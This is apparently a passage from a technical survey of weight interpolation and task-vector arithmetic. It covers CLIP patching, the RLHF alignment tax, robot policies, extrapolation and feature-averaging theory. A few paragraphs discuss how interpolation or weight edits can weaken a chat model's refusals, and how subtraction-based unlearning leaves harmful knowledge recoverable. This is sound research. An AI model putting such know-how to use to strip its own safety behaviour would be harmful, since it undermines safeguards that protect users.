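PAINT can also improve accuracy on classes that fine-tuning left out. Ilharco and colleagues split the classes of each of the nine datasets in half, patched ViT-L/14 on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the untrained half rose in all nine cases, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. In another experiment, they patched the model to count objects, training it on images with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects. Its accuracy on images with 3, 7 or 10 objects rose from 59% to over 99%.

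Ilharco and colleagues also patched CLIP against misleading text. If someone sticks a note with the word "dog" on a cat, CLIP may classify the picture as a dog. They digitally added wrong class names to photographs of scenes and patched the model on these images. Its accuracy on 110 real photographs of objects with misleading notes rose by 41 percentage points, although none of those objects belonged to the trained classes.

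In these cases, a new skill generalised. However, the figures compare the patched model with the original CLIP, so they do not separate the effect of interpolation from that of fine-tuning. Transfer can also fail between similar tasks. For example, patching on one set of satellite images lowered accuracy on another by 1.3 points.

### Averaging throughout a sequence of tasks

Sequential patching requires a developer to know when one task ends and the next begins. In *Momentum-based Weight Interpolation of Strong Zero-Shot Models for Continual Learning*, Stojanovski, Roth and Akata (2022) avoid this requirement by averaging weights at every training step. They keep two copies of CLIP. The fast copy trains on each task as it arrives. The slow copy, which becomes the finished model, starts at θ0 and keeps an exponential moving average of the fast copy's weights.

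They divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each, and Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks of twenty classes each. After the last task, the model had to choose among all the classes. The table gives its accuracy in percent. Replay means storing some earlier examples and continuing to train on them.

| Training method | CIFAR-100, fast copy only | CIFAR-100, with averaging | Tiny ImageNet, fast copy only | Tiny ImageNet, with averaging |
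|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.4 | 77.5 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 74.1 | 77.3 | 66.6 | 71.6 |
| Replay, 500 examples | 76.7 | 82.0 | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| Replay, 5,000 examples | 83.2 | 84.9 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

Zero-shot CLIP scored 63.1% and 58.5% on these tests, and fine-tuning on all the tasks together gave 87.2% and 78.9%. Averaging improved every method. On CIFAR-100, replay with averaging and 500 examples did almost as well as ordinary replay with 5,000.

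Better retention may not be the only cause of the gain. Stojanovski and colleagues trained with a constant learning rate, which leaves noise in the weights that a moving average removes. An average without the pretrained weights might have given some of the same gain. They also tested only on the classes in the sequence, so the results do not show whether CLIP kept its abilities on other tasks.

With a decay of 0.9999, the highest value tested, the pretrained weights make up less than 1% of the slow copy after about 46,000 steps. A fixed decay therefore can't preserve the pretrained model's abilities through an indefinitely long sequence of tasks.

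### Language models trained on human feedback

Developers often fine-tune language models to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training can damage the model's other abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax.

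In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. They had first fine-tuned it to follow instructions, so θ0 here is the instruction-following model and θ1 is the same model after RLHF. In their main experiments, they had the model write 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, trained it on the highest-scoring answer to each, and repeated this for ten rounds. As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

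Lin and colleagues compared interpolation between θ0 and θ1 with early stopping, penalising changes to the weights, distillation from θ0, and LoRA, which limits fine-tuning to a small number of added weights. All of these methods reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. At a given reward, interpolation kept more of the model's other abilities than nearly all the other methods did. Using a different α for different groups of layers improved the trade-off further.

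Replaying pretraining data was the strongest alternative to interpolation. Even with four times as much replay data as RLHF data, it beat interpolation on reading comprehension but did worse on common-sense questions and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text was too small a part of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens to cover every ability. Interpolation doesn't require listing the abilities worth keeping, because θ0 already contains them.

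They recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without lowering the reward. In their formula, this gives the weights from after RLHF only a 20% share. The claim would be easier to believe if 0.2 were the share from before RLHF, so developers should check the reward at both 0.2 and 0.8.

Interpolation might also restore safety behaviour. If a chat model refuses dangerous requests, and fine-tuning on a company's documents weakens those refusals, moving back towards θ0 should recover some of them. But if RLHF taught the refusals, moving back towards the model from before RLHF would weaken them. Lin and colleagues' reward model covers helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the reward could stay steady even if refusals change. Testing for recovery would require measuring, at each α, how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

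### Robot policies

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction into movements. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied interpolation to such policies and called the method RETAIN. They measured both how well the policies retained old skills and how well the new skills generalised.

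They taught a robot arm to wipe a whiteboard, using 50 demonstrations by a human operator, and to put plates in a dish rack, using 100. They recorded the demonstrations for each task in a single setting, with small changes such as the eraser's position or the plate's colour. The pretrained policy had learned from data that included about 76,000 recordings of robots in 564 scenes. After fine-tuning, they tested it in three ways:

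- on the new task in the scene of the demonstrations,
- on the new task with different objects, backgrounds and camera positions, and
- on other tasks, in 44 trials with 17 different instructions.

Scores on the new tasks include partial credit. For example, picking up the eraser earns 0.2, and removing at least 90% of the text earns 1. The ordinary fine-tuning methods scored about 70% to 80% in the original scene but only 30% to 50% on average in changed scenes, where RETAIN scored over 60% on the plates and nearly 80% on the whiteboard. RETAIN also matched the pretrained policy on the other tasks. Each evaluation on a new task had only ten trials, so small differences mean little, but the gap in changed scenes is large and appears in both tasks.

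For these results, Yadav and colleagues chose α on one changed scene and tested on two others. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning usually improved RETAIN further. Without interpolation, the same data nearly always helped the policy keep its old skills but did not always help with the new task in changed scenes, so keeping old skills is not enough to generalise a new one.

A lower learning rate had a similar limitation in a simulated task, where it slowed the loss of old skills but reduced the score in changed scenes. Interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights also produces policies that early stopping would miss, because the direction of the weight changes varied greatly during training, so fine-tuning did not follow the straight line between the two sets of weights.

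The gains in changed scenes were smaller in simulation, where the pretrained policy had learned from only 5,300 recordings. To test whether pretraining data matters, Yadav and colleagues compared three policies for the real robot. One was pretrained on 20,000 recordings, another on about 76,000, and the third on those 76,000 plus data from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. All three did about equally well on the plates in the original scene, but the gain from interpolation in changed scenes grew with the amount of pretraining data. This fits the idea that the ability to handle new conditions comes from θ0.

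θ0 could not supply the new skill itself. In simulation, models close to the pretrained policy scored almost zero on the new tasks. WiSE-FT on ImageNet is different in this respect, since zero-shot CLIP already does the task well and even a small α gives a useful classifier.

The simulated policy has a vision encoder, a language model and a part that produces the movements. Yadav and colleagues gave each part its own α on a task with two mugs and two plates. The best models kept the fine-tuned vision encoder and movement part unchanged and used α = 0.8 for the language model. Across three simulated tasks, interpolating only the language model did about as well as interpolating everything. The paper does not report this comparison on the real robot.

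Freezing the language model during fine-tuning was one of the methods that did worse than RETAIN in changed scenes on the real robot. Freezing leaves the language model unchanged, whereas the best interpolated models kept 80% of the changes that fine-tuning made to it.

Yadav and colleagues also taught one policy both real tasks in sequence. They fine-tuned it to handle plates and interpolated, then fine-tuned the result on the whiteboard task and interpolated again. In both original and changed scenes, the final policy did better on both tasks than a policy fine-tuned sequentially with pretraining data. Two tasks are too few to tell whether losses would build up as they did over PAINT's nine tasks.

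### Direct and reasoning language models

Many developers release one version of a language model that answers directly and another that first writes out a long chain of reasoning. The reasoning version is usually more accurate on hard problems, but the extra tokens it produces take more time and money, so the old skill worth keeping is the ability to answer briefly.

The section on straight paths covered Yang and colleagues' mixes of two Qwen3 models. They also mixed Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of the first model fine-tuned to reason at length. The table gives accuracy and average answer length on the same five sets of maths problems, where α is the reasoning model's share of the mix.

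| α | Qwen3-4B accuracy (%) | Tokens | 7B pair accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 78.4 | 4,489 | 34.6 | 1,262 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 4,937 | 52.0 | 2,328 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 5,858 | 57.6 | 6,682 |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 8,684 | 66.2 | 8,975 |
| 1 | 88.2 | 11,967 | 67.3 | 11,187 |

At α = 0.7, the Qwen3 mix was more accurate than the reasoning model and used 27% fewer tokens. Almost all of the gain in accuracy comes from solving about one more problem in each of two sets of 30 competition problems. The 7B mix used 20% fewer tokens but was 1.1 points less accurate than its reasoning model. The saving in tokens is therefore better established than the gain in accuracy.

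Whether a small loss of accuracy is worth the saving depends on the price of a token. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, propose a score that combines the two:

score = accuracy − 10 ln(T/10,000 + 1)

where accuracy is in percent and T is the average number of tokens. They report that interpolation can improve a model's score. Applied to Yang and colleagues' results, the formula gives 83.6 for the Qwen3 mix at α = 0.7 and 80.3 for its reasoning model. For the 7B pair, both score 59.8, so the shorter answers exactly offset the lost accuracy.

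Reasoning length changes unevenly with α, and a small change can determine whether the model reasons at length. None of the Qwen3 mix's answers used the explicit thinking mode at α = 0.3, compared with 64% at α = 0.5 and all at α = 0.7. Yang and colleagues then choose α separately for each question.

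## Going past the endpoints and subtracting fine-tuning, from 2022

The mixes of direct and reasoning models all had a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1, but the formula does not require this. With the task vector τ = θ1 − θ0, we can write interpolation as

θ(α) = θ0 + ατ

and let α be any number. Above 1, the model continues past the fine-tuned weights in the direction that fine-tuning took, which researchers call extrapolation. Below 0, it moves away from the pretrained weights in the opposite direction, which they call negating or subtracting the task vector.

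The three-weight network in the first section had weights (0.20, −1.00, 0.50) before fine-tuning and (0.60, −0.80, 0.50) after it, so τ = (0.40, 0.20, 0). At α = 1.5 the weights are (0.80, −0.70, 0.50), and at α = −0.5 they are (0.00, −1.10, 0.50). In both cases the first weight lies outside the range from 0.20 to 0.60, so neither result is an average of the two models.

### Subtracting a task vector

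In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task vectors and tested whether subtracting one makes a model lose an ability. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder separately on eight tasks, such as reading digits and recognising car models, and subtracted each task vector from the pretrained weights. They tried 21 values of α from 0 to −1 and kept the most negative one that preserved at least 95% of the original accuracy on ImageNet, the control task.

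Any large enough change to the weights might hurt performance on the target task, so they also tried random vectors that matched the task vector's length in each layer. A third method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on the target task. Each cell below lists average accuracy on the eight target tasks, then accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | CLIP ViT-B/32 (%) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) |
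|---|---:|---:|
| Pretrained | 48.3 / 63.4 | 64.8 / 75.5 |
| Task vector subtracted | 24.0 / 60.9 | 19.0 / 72.9 |
| Random vector | 45.7 / 61.5 | 60.9 / 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 / 0.3 | 3.9 / 16.3 |

On the larger model, the task vector and the random vector each lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points. The task vector lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points and the random vector by only 3.9, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Gradient ascent ruined the model, but interpolating between the pretrained model and the gradient-ascent model gave better trade-offs than subtraction.

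Subtraction worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had raised accuracy most. On ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% for handwritten digits but only from 68.3% to 50.8% for photographs of scenes. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that if fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on a task, the task vector poorly reflects what makes the model good or bad at it. This is a serious limitation, because fine-tuning can add little to a behaviour that the model already shows strongly.

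They also used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large produce less toxic text. They fine-tuned the model on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the task vector, and had a classifier judge 1,000 texts from each model. They measured side effects by perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretrained | 4.8 | 16.4 |
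| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |

The researchers chose the largest subtraction that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original, which partly explains the perplexity of 16.9. The effect was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the share of toxic texts fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

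A task vector also contains changes that depend more on the training settings than on the task. *NegMerge* (2024) tries to filter these out by fine-tuning several times with different settings. It averages the resulting task vectors, but sets a weight's change to zero unless the change has the same sign in every run. This assumes that changes caused by the task will agree in sign across runs. For example, changes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 average to 0.2, while 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 become 0.

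### Adding task vectors and making analogies

To combine k tasks in one model, Ilharco and colleagues add their task vectors:

θ = θ0 + λ(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_k)

They choose the scale λ on validation data. Parallel patching, from the previous section, is the special case where λ is at most 1/k.

Models made by adding two vectors averaged 98.9% of the accuracy of separate fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%. Vectors from different tasks were usually close to perpendicular, which may limit interference between them. The main exceptions were related tasks, such as the two that use satellite images.

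Adding a vector from one task can also help with another, but the evidence for this is weaker. Ilharco and colleagues tried adding each of 427 task vectors from public models to T5 language models fine-tuned on four text tasks. Using the vector that scored best on each task's validation data raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

Task vectors can also express analogies. If A is to B as C is to D, the vector τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should help with task D even without training data for it. For example, a developer might have labelled product reviews from Amazon but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. The developer can train one model to predict the text of Yelp reviews and another to predict the text of Amazon reviews, then subtract the second model's weights from the first's to represent the change of domain. Adding this difference to the Amazon sentiment vector gives an estimate of the Yelp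 sentiment vector.

This raised the accuracy of T5-small on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. With the roles of the two datasets reversed, T5-base rose from 90.8% to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% from labelled data. T5-large gained only 0.1 points on Yelp.

A similar experiment used photographs and sketches of 125 kinds of object. To recognise sketched lions, one can take the vector for sketched dogs and add the difference between the vectors for photographed lions and photographed dogs. Across four such cases and three CLIP models, such analogies raised accuracy by 3.4 points over the pretrained model, about as much as training on 100 labelled examples. Unlike plain extrapolation, this method uses data from the new style to choose which way to move the weights.

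The weight difference from fine-tuning can also be added to weights other than θ0. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) take the difference from fine-tuning one version of a language model and add it to the base model of another version. They report that the result often performs comparably to a fine-tuned model of that other version.

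### Linearity and weight disentanglement

If a network's output were linear in its weights near θ0, adding task vectors would add their effects on the output. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this by applying CLIP's ordinary task vectors to the network's first-order expansion around θ0, described in the section on straight paths. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, this linearised network would perform about as well as the real fine-tuned one, but it was much less accurate on single tasks at every model size. CLIP's fine-tuning therefore goes beyond the regime in which averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs.

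They then fine-tuned the linearised network itself, so that training could find the vector that works best in it. The table gives results for ViT-B/32. The middle column gives accuracy after adding eight vectors, as a share of the separate models' accuracy. The last column gives accuracy on the task to forget, where lower is better, again keeping at least 95% of ImageNet accuracy.

| Method | Eight vectors added (%) | Share of separate models' accuracy (%) | One vector subtracted (%) |
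|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary network and vectors | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| Linearised network, ordinary vectors | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| Linearised network, linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |

Linearised fine-tuning improved both addition and subtraction. On ViT-L/14, it gained 3.4 points when adding tasks and lowered accuracy on the task to forget by a further 10.1 points when subtracting. However, the finished model is the expansion rather than an ordinary network, so both training and use require computing the first-order term, ∇f·τ, as well as f, which multiplies the computation by a constant factor.

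The second row is informative because the linearised network was worse in absolute terms but lost a smaller share of its accuracy when the tasks were combined. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain this with a property they call weight disentanglement. A model has it if each task vector changes the output only on inputs from its own task. For two tasks, they measure departures from this by

ξ(α_1, α_2) = P_1[ŷ(α_1τ_1) ≠ ŷ(α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2)] + P_2[ŷ(α_2τ_2) ≠ ŷ(α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2)]

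Here ŷ(v) is the predicted class with weights θ0 + v, and P_1 and P_2 are the shares of inputs from tasks 1 and 2 on which the two predictions differ. If adding a satellite-image vector changes 4% of the predictions on digits, and adding the digit vector changes 6% of the predictions on satellite images, then ξ is 0.10.

Linearity alone does not make ξ zero. In a linear model, the satellite vector still changes the output on a digit x unless ∇f(x, θ0)·τ_2 is zero. A non-linear network can be disentangled if each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs. Disentanglement also does not imply accuracy, since a vector can leave the outputs on other tasks unchanged and still do badly on its own task.

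In the pretrained CLIP model, ξ was small near θ0 but grew once both coefficients exceeded 1, so task vectors interfere more when a developer extrapolates. Pretraining seems to produce the property. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on the same tasks from random weights, the separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%.

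### Extrapolating preference training

Preference training, such as the RLHF in the previous section, usually starts from a model that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has taught to imitate good answers. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes the SFT model as θ0 and the preference-trained model as θ1, and uses an α above 1. If preference training changes the weights only slightly and quality is still rising at θ1, a further step in the same direction should improve quality further.

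They tested this on Zephyr-7B, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They stopped some runs early, then chose α with a reward model on 1,000 held-out instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's answers over a GPT-4 baseline's, corrected for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for long answers. The SFT model scored 8.7%.

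| Share of DPO training | Best α | Win rate at α = 1 (%) | Win rate at best α (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9.0 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

After extrapolation, the model with 20% of the training outperformed the fully trained one, using about 3 GPU-hours in total instead of 12. Zheng and colleagues also improved twelve public models by 0.3 to 4.5 points, with α between 1.1 and 1.5.

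Extrapolation amplifies unwanted changes too. On the held-out instructions, the 20% model's answers grew from 294 to 567 tokens. To study this, they trained models first on the pairs where the better answer was longest relative to the worse one. After 10% of the training, such a model had a reward of 4.62, compared with 3.59 for the ordinary one. But extrapolation raised its reward only to 4.69, while the ordinary model reached 5.82. The biased vector combined changes that made answers better with changes that made them longer, and extrapolating further along it soon stopped helping.

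The alignment tax usually grew as well. DPO had raised the partially trained models' scores on a truthfulness test but made them worse at school maths, and extrapolation increased both effects.

### How far one can go

Zheng and colleagues found that quality rose with α up to a point, then fell sharply. Models past that point wrote gibberish or failed to end their answers. The limit was above α = 9 for a briefly trained model but below 1.1 for Storm-7B, which had been through three rounds of preference training and collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

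The size of τ explains part of this. In Zephyr, SFT moved the weights about 28 times as far as DPO did. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a pretrained model through its SFT version, the resulting model usually did not improve and sometimes collapsed. A given α is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how far the weights have already moved.

Whether to extrapolate depends on where the loss is lowest along the line. Suppose the loss is roughly c(α − α*)² plus a constant. If training stopped early, α* is above 1 and extrapolation helps at first. If training went too far, α* is below 1 and the developer should interpolate instead. The value of α* also depends on which data we use to measure the loss.

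Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, trained language models on data that arrived in long stretches from one domain, user or task at a time. After each stretch, they applied only a fraction of the weight change. This often gave better average performance across all the domains or tasks than applying the full change, especially after longer stretches.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extrapolates along the line through two checkpoints of a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. As α rose from −0.5 to 1.5, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat, but fewer programs exceeded their resource limits and more gave wrong answers. Outside that range, the model's output collapsed. The stable range was narrower for a model with 7 billion weights.

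Extrapolation also does not reproduce what more training would have done. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) fitted a straight line to the first 75 steps of a reinforcement-learning run and compared its continuation with the real run. By step 500, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weight changes had fallen to 0.35, and the predicted change was 2.7 times too long.

A small rise in loss does not guarantee that a model still works. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tests task vectors on robot policies. Adding two vectors raised the loss on recorded demonstrations by only 0.05, but the policy collapsed when it controlled the robot. Subtracting one vector raised the loss by 0.09 without causing a collapse. Subtraction removed one skill while sparing another in two of five pairs.

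### Steering by weight differences

Developers can also use small weight differences to control a model's style. *First-Order Steering* (2026) trains adapters, small sets of added weights, to make language models use archaic language, analogies or bullet points. It then converts the weight changes into steering vectors, which are added to the network's intermediate values while it runs. Changing a layer's weights by ΔW changes its output for input h by ΔWh, so adding a suitable vector to that output can have a similar effect. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues treat both fine-tuning and steering as forms of weight update.

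Fine-tuning and steering are not interchangeable, however. Many networks add each block's output to its input. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning a block changes only the output it adds, while steering after the block can also change the input that passed through. Training both together outperformed training either alone.

### Whether subtraction removes an ability or hides it

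The digit result suggests that some of the ability remains after subtraction. A model with no information about which of the ten digits an image shows would be right about 10% of the time. The edited ViT-L/14 was right only 2.7% of the time, so its answers must still depend on the digit in the image.

Subtraction is also reversible, since anyone who has the task vector can add it back. Even without the vector, further fine-tuning may bring an ability back. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five chat models so that they refused fewer requests or gave shorter answers, then fine-tuned them further without trying to undo the edit. Training that pushed against the edited behaviour weakened it but reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average, so the models had recovered the old behaviour through other changes to the weights.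 These edits came from a direction in the models' intermediate values, not a task vector, so the effect of subtracting a task vector might be more or less durable.

*Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning and then subtracting did not remove all the harmful knowledge from language models. A lower score on the target task is therefore weak evidence of removal. A better test would be to fine-tune the edited model briefly on that task and see whether it learns faster than a model that never had the ability.

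### Why the robustness gains may not carry over

If changing the weights has roughly the same effect as combining the two models' logits in the same proportions, extrapolation can misclassify an input that both original models classify correctly. For example, the pretrained model might put the correct class 5 logits ahead of its nearest rival, and the fine-tuned model might put it 1 ahead. The lead is then 3 at α = 0.5, but −0.5 × 5 + 1.5 × 1 = −1 at α = 1.5. Averaging logits can't cause this error because it never gives either model a negative coefficient.

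Fine-tuning often weakens correct predictions in this way on images unlike the fine-tuning data. In the WiSE-FT experiments on ImageNet, average accuracy on the shifted sets was already falling steeply as α approached 1. Going past 1 moves the model further from the pretrained weights, which interpolation uses to recover accuracy. If the model learned a shortcut during fine-tuning, extrapolation may strengthen that too, as it did with long answers.

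Extrapolation could still help under a distribution shift if fine-tuning stopped while it was improving accuracy on the shifted data. But the gains in the language-model experiments are in preference ratings and reward, which do not test this. A developer would need to measure accuracy on shifted data with α above 1.

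## Why an average can beat both endpoints, from 2023

In the WiSE-FT experiments on ImageNet and five shifted sets, the halfway model was more accurate than both the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned one. There are four main explanations:

- The two models make different errors, and each is more confident on the kind of data where it is better.
- The average relies on more features of the image than either model does, so it matters less if one of them misleads.
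- The two models lie towards the edges of a region of low loss, and the average lies nearer its centre.
- Fine-tuning makes both useful and noisy changes to the weights, and a partial step reduces the harm from the noise by more than it gives up in useful change.

These explanations are compatible, so the question is how much of the gain each accounts for.

### Different errors and confidence

Suppose the zero-shot model scores the correct class 3 logits above a wrong class on one image and 1 logit below it on another, while the fine-tuned model has these margins swapped. Each model gets one image right. When their logits are averaged, the correct class is ahead by 1 on both images.

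Wortsman and colleagues looked for this pattern after fine-tuning only CLIP's last layer, where averaging weights is the same as averaging logits. They measured how often only one of the two models, pretrained or fine-tuned, was right, and found them diverse on both reference and shifted data. For comparison, they used two last layers trained on different halves of ImageNet, because two trained on the same images end up almost identical.

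They also found that when the fine-tuned and zero-shot models disagreed, the halfway model more often gave the fine-tuned model's answer on ImageNet and the zero-shot model's answer on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2. This fits their measurements of the gap between each model's top two logits, covered in the section on output ensembles.

Averaging the outputs of two networks that make different errors can improve accuracy even when the networks don't share a loss basin. EfficientNet-B6, a separately trained classifier, scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% on the shifted sets. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged its logits equally with those of zero-shot CLIP, the scores were 86.2% and 75.9%. The shifted score was higher than either network's alone, although their architectures differ and no line in weight space joins them.

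Zhu and colleagues' comparison showed that averaging outputs also reproduces most of the gain when the weights can be interpolated, so only a small part of the gain seems to need an explanation specific to weights.

### Images that both models get wrong

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) grouped the images in each test set by which of the zero-shot, fine-tuned and averaged (WiSE-FT) models classified them correctly. The averaged model was right on many images that both of the others got wrong, especially in the shifted sets, so it does more than choose between their answers. Images that both of the others got right and the averaged model got wrong made up only about 0.5% of each set.

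On some sets, including ImageNet-R, these corrections contributed more than the whole gain over the better endpoint. On the images that exactly one endpoint got right, the averaged model did worse than the better endpoint, so the gain on these sets can't come from picking the right endpoint's answer.

Lin and colleagues illustrate how two wrong answers can average to a right one. In the training data, dogs have black fur and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and fur. For a brown dog on grass, they give these scores:

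| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the scores corrects an error if the two models prefer different wrong classes and both score the correct class close enough behind, whatever caused their errors. If the first class is correct and the scores are (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8), the average is still wrong. The corrected images are therefore evidence that averaging scores helps, but not that the models use different features. As evidence of different features, Lin and colleagues offer maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions. In their examples, the zero-shot and fine-tuned models used different regions, and the averaged model used a wider range of them.

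### A model of invariant and spurious features

Lin and colleagues turn this example into a mathematical model with three classes. An invariant feature, such as an animal's shape, indicates the correct class in both the training and shifted data. A spurious feature, such as the background, always does so in the training data, but under a shift it has probability p of taking a random value from those associated with the three classes. It therefore indicates each wrong class with probability p/3. This random choice is made once per class for each shifted distribution, so all the dogs might appear on grass. The accuracies below are averages over possible shifts.

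The model assumes unlimited training data, very little noise, equally strong features that do not overlap, and spurious features that fail independently. The logit for a class is then the number of the network's features that point to it.

Suppose two networks each use two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common. In a single network, the correct class always has two votes, so a wrong class can win only if all three spurious features point to it. If two point to one wrong class and the third to the other, there is a tie. Counting ties as half right, the accuracies are

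single network: 1 − 5p³/27

average of the two: 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

At p = 0.9, the predicted accuracy is 86.5% for the single network and 97.3% for the average, close to the 86.6% and 97.4% in Lin and colleagues' simulations. Their main text gives the single network's error as p³/9, but their proof gives 5p³/27, which matches the simulations. In the average, the correct class has four certain votes, so it can lose only if at least five of the six spurious features point to the same wrong class.

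The average uses twice as many spurious features as either network and is more robust, because the errors those features cause are spread over different classes. Much research on distribution shift instead tries to make networks ignore spurious features. The gain does not depend on having more invariant features. If both networks used the same two invariant features, each feature would count twice in the averaged logits, and the accuracy would still be 97.3%. If they used the same three spurious features, averaging their outputs would not help.

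The independence assumption is the most likely to fail in practice. If someone photographs dogs in a cowshed, the background, the lighting and nearby objects may all point to "cow", and using more of these features would not help. Averaging can hurt if one network has learned no invariant features and the other has learned several.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to images of handwritten digits. In the training data, the colour of each patch indicated the digit, and in the test data each patch could take a random colour. At p = 0.8, two networks scored 48.6% and 49.3%, and averaging their outputs gave 55.3%. An ensemble of 16 networks reached 64.9%. When all the patches in an image had the same colour, leaving only one spurious feature, averaging made no difference. This supports the prediction that averaging helps only when there are several spurious features,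 but the networks started from random weights, so the experiment did not test interpolation.

### Shared features and averaged weights

The same model suggests why averaging weights can work better than averaging outputs. Each network multiplies a weight that selects a feature by a weight that connects it to a class, like the toy network y = abx. If both networks use a feature with weights (1, 1), the midpoint's product is also 1. If only one network uses it, the midpoint of (1, 1) and (0, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), whose product is 0.25, whereas averaging the outputs gives 0.5. Shared features therefore count four times as much as unshared ones when weights are averaged, but only twice as much when outputs are averaged.

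Averaging weights helps if the features the networks share are mostly invariant. In one simulation, each network used five invariant and twenty spurious features, and the two shared four invariant features and one spurious feature. Each network alone was about 94% accurate at p = 0.9. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 98.9%, and averaging their weights raised it to 99.9%. If the networks share mostly spurious features, averaging weights can do worse.

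The evidence for real networks is indirect. Lin and colleagues compared averaging weights with averaging outputs for zero-shot CLIP and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. These two models should share features useful for ImageNet's classes. Averaging weights did better than averaging outputs on ImageNet's shifted test sets, but no better on datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches fewer useful features. They call the greater overlap in invariant features a conjecture because they cannot identify which features a real network uses.

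### Overconfidence and BANG

In this model, a network with weights λ times as large in both layers has logits λ² times as large. With five features per network, once λ² exceeds 5, a one-vote lead in the confident network outweighs all of the other network's features combined. The average then gives the confident network's answer unless that network has a tie.

Fine-tuned CLIP is also overconfident. On ImageNet-A, the model with all weights fine-tuned gave its chosen class an average probability above 0.7 but was right only 37% of the time. On shifted images that only the zero-shot model got right, the fine-tuned model was typically more confident in its wrong answer than the zero-shot model was in the right one. Wortsman and colleagues found that models are more confident where they are better when the last layer is fine-tuned, but this does not seem to hold fully when all the weights are.

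To remedy this, Lin and colleagues propose BANG (Balanced Averaging), which changes the fine-tuning and then averages the weights as before. BANG fine-tunes with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to, for example, 0.9 and divides the rest among the other classes. It also uses Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels. Each cell gives CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet, then its average accuracy on the five shifted sets.

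| Fine-tuning | Before averaging (%) | After averaging (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 82.0 / 54.3 | 82.1 / 63.9 |
| Mixup | 83.0 / 56.8 | 81.5 / 64.7 |
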